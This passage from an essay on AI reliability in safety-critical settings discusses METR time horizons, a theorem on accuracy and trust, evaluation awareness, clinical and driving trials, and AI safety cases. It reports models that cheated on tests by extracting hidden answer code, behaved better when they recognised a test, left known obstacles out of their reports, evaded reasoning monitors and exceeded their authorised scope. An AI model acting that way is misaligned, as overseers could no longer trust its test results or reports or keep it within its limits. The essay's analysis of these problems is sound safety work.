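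Suppliers also replace their models quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. Measuring a small fleet's death rate on the road can take more than a decade, and by the end nobody would be selling the model used at the start. A car maker can insist on keeping one version, but then it has to keep that version running without the supplier's improvements.

### Time horizons and reliability

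METR's best-known measure shows how far apart capability and reliability can be. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes with a given probability. METR runs each model on many software tasks and fits a curve of the form

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)ᵏ

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon at 50% success, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

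On METR's older set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

The two horizons imply a k of about 0.58. If the same curve held at higher reliability, Claude Opus 4.5 would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds, and 99.9% only on tasks that take about an eighth of a second. These are extrapolations, and METR declines to publish a 99% horizon. METR (2026) estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, which agrees with the 3/n rule. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults, because if 2% of them were broken, no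 model could score above 98% and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

A software architect for driver-assistance systems told Bosch and colleagues that he works to a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. A model that fails one in five 27-minute programming tasks has 0.44 failures per hour of human work, about 44 million times the target. The comparison is rough, because a failed programming task seldom hurts anyone. But even a model that completed 99.9% of hour-long tasks would fail 100,000 times as often as the target allows.

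Time horizons have grown since then. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the new set, before a correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

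METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow about as fast as the published ones. A 99% horizon of seven seconds that doubled every four months would reach an hour in about three years, but the model would still fail about one in 100 tasks of that length.

The measurements themselves are getting harder to interpret:

- METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The model had exploited faults in the test, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and METR detected this more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same setup.
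- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. By the account in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remain weaker where success takes judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI evaluations that models designed for them useful.

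Success rates in real work are lower than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, and 35% of those of four to eight hours. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. For safety, the variation between tasks matters as much as the average, because a company that tested its agent on monitoring training runs and then used it to write those kinds of code would overestimate its success rate about threefold.

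### A theorem about accuracy and trust

Better models will fail less often, but could one ever be as capable as a person and also be perfectly trustworthy? Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that it could not, under strict definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may reply "don't know".
- People trust the system if they assume that it is accurate.
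- A system reasons at human level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The proof adapts the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing on the limits of logic and computation. Take a system A that judges whether computer programs always come to an end, and write a program G that does the following:

1. G asks A whether G always ends.
2. If A answers yes, G runs for ever.
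3. If A gives any other answer, G stops at once.

If A answered yes when asked whether G stops, G would run for ever and the answer would be wrong. An accurate A therefore cannot answer yes, which means that G stops. Answering no would also be wrong, so A has to reply "don't know". But anyone who trusts A to be accurate can follow this reasoning and conclude that G stops, which solves a problem that A cannot solve.

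This short version assumes that A always finishes and gives the same answer each time, but the full proof drops both assumptions. Retraining A to handle G does not help, because someone can write a new G that calls the retrained system. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, finding routes through a network, and judging whether a program ever enters a harmful state. They also prove a version for systems that give calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers.

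The theorem has little bearing on whether a car or a medical device can be safe enough. Safety standards do not require a system that is never wrong, and engineers who trust a system believe that its risk is below a limit. The problems in the proof are also unusual, because each one refers to the system that has to solve it, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system could still solve a vast number of other problems. An accurate system abstains when given one of these problems, so the theorem shows a limit on its abilities rather than a danger. The theorem matters more for plans to have one AI system certify others, because the certifier could then be given programs that call the certifier itself.

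### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. The tests accurately measured emissions under test conditions, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Language models can pose the same problem without being programmed to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether records of conversations and agent tasks came from tests or from real use. The best model reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that this ability can affect behaviour. Models took fewer forbidden covert actions when their written reasoning mentioned that they were being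 tested.

Suppose a model recognises a share a of all tests and never misbehaves in those, while in the others it misbehaves with probability p, as it does in use. After n tests without misbehaviour, the 3/n rule gives

p ≤ 3 / ((1 − a) · n)

at 95% confidence. If the model recognises no tests, 10,000 clean ones support a limit of 3 in 10,000. If it recognises 95% of them, the limit is 6 in 1,000, and if it recognises all of them, the tests are no evidence about p. Testers do not know a, and it seems to be rising. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

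A pedestrian detector that sees one image at a time has few clues that it is being tested, although a network can learn to tell simulated streets from real ones. An agent has many more, because it reads its instructions, explores its surroundings and remembers what it has done. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a chapter on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating the company's own coding traffic.

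Failed tests remain informative, because a model that misbehaves when it may be under observation is unlikely to behave better unobserved. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests had found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, the limits on what it may access and do, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Reuters. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also attributes the decision to safety concerns. The decision shows that a test can stop a release. Staying within scope is the most basic safety constraint for an agent connected to a power grid or a hospital's records. GPT-6.2 Astra followed within two months and passed its tests, but this is weaker evidence than GPT-6.1's failure because the newer model showed more signs of recognising tests.

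### Trials in clinics and cars

Few trials have tested general-purpose models in critical work rather than on written cases and benchmarks. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest, which covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an OpenAI language model that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes, and others did not. In a sample of visits that independent physicians reviewed, clinicians with the model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

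The clinicians made every decision, so the model could do harm only by distracting or misleading them. This role is less risky than proposing the diagnosis, because doctors readily accept wrong suggestions. The study found no significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. Some of the researchers were OpenAI employees. Like the MASAI trial, the study measured common errors and could not have detected a rare fatal one.

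NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model for driving that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. The model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult situations than a version that only produced paths. It took 99 milliseconds per decision, so speed is no longer an obvious objection to such models. But a relative improvement in planning accuracy doesn't show how often the model fails dangerously.

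Industrial uses are at an earlier stage. Al-Refai and colleagues surveyed agents for power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks. In all four fields, they found no safety guarantees when conditions change or someone attacks the system, no standard tests of trustworthiness, little use of formal verification together with runtime monitors, and inadequate human oversight.

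### Broad knowledge and rare cases

The best argument for putting general-purpose models in cars is that narrow models fail on cases missing from their data, and nobody can list those cases in advance. General-purpose models are trained on a large part of the world's text and images, which includes people pushing bicycles, people in costumes and people lying in the road. They may also have learned that a child often follows a ball rolling into the street, or that someone just hit by a car could be underneath it. That last event is easy to describe in words, though Cruise's engineers had dismissed it as an insane hypothetical.

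This is a serious argument because it addresses the weakness that more road testing cannot remove. But it has not yet been tested in safety-critical use, and a model with broad knowledge can be less reliable in other situations. Suppose that in 10,000 hours a narrow system fails dangerously once in ordinary scenes and four times in unusual ones. A general model that halves the failures in unusual scenes but fails four times in ordinary ones would make the car less safe, with six failures instead of five. Using both systems could be better than using either alone if they do not fail on the same people. Kim and colleagues found that large language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which is a reason to measure how often the two systems fail together before relying on the combination.

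Engineers can also use a general-purpose model's broad knowledge for tasks where a mistake would cause delays rather than deaths. A language model can suggest hazards that a team has overlooked, search driving records for unusual scenes, or write conventional code that people and programs then check. A manager at a company that makes crew-planning software for airlines told Bosch and colleagues that AI now generates 22% of its production code. Such code can go through the usual reviews and tests, but models produce it faster than people can check it, so the number of reviewers limits how much can be used.

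### Safety cases from AI laboratories

AI laboratories have begun to borrow the safety case from engineering, mostly to argue that a model will not cause a catastrophe. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four arguments that a developer could make:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Control measures would prevent one even if the model tried.
- The model is capable of causing a catastrophe but can be trusted not to.
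- Credible AI advisers judge the model to be safe.

The easiest safety argument to test is that a model is unable to cause harm, but this argument is becoming harder to make. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its highest cybersecurity threshold, "Critical", so the company's argument for releasing the model must rely on safeguards. The inability argument also fails for most safety-critical roles, because a model that can drive a car can also crash it. Arguments that a model will behave well depend on tests that the model may be able to distinguish from real use. AI advisers need a separate safety case.

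In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby compare AI laboratories' approach to assurance with the engineering of critical systems such as flight controls. They worry that developers define the system too narrowly, for instance as the model without the people and organisations that use it. They also find too little discussion of which risks are tolerable, and no theory to justify the necessary confidence in a model's behaviour. Critical systems require orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday software, and developers cannot make everyday methods rigorous enough just by applying more of them.

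The hardest criticism to answer is that no theory links the tests a language model has passed to its behaviour on the next unfamiliar request. Other safety claims can rest on the 3/n rule, a proof about a controller or the physics of braking, each of which links evidence to future behaviour. A laboratory could reply that it claims only that its safeguards make a catastrophe unlikely, not that the failure rate is 10⁻⁹. That reply is reasonable when the model is used as a chatbot, but not when a manufacturer wants to build it into cars or ventilators.

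The independence of evaluators is also a problem. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR disclosed this and still reported the cheating, but an aviation authority would not let a manufacturer approve the assessor's report. Even having an outside adviser did not prevent the Nimrod's safety case from failing.

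A hospital or car maker cannot simply adopt the AI developer's safety case, because that case covers different harms. For example, a model that is very unlikely to help anyone build a weapon may still select an adult dose of a drug for a child. An organization that uses the model in a safety-critical role has to define the task, limit what the model can do, and collect evidence that it is safe for that use.
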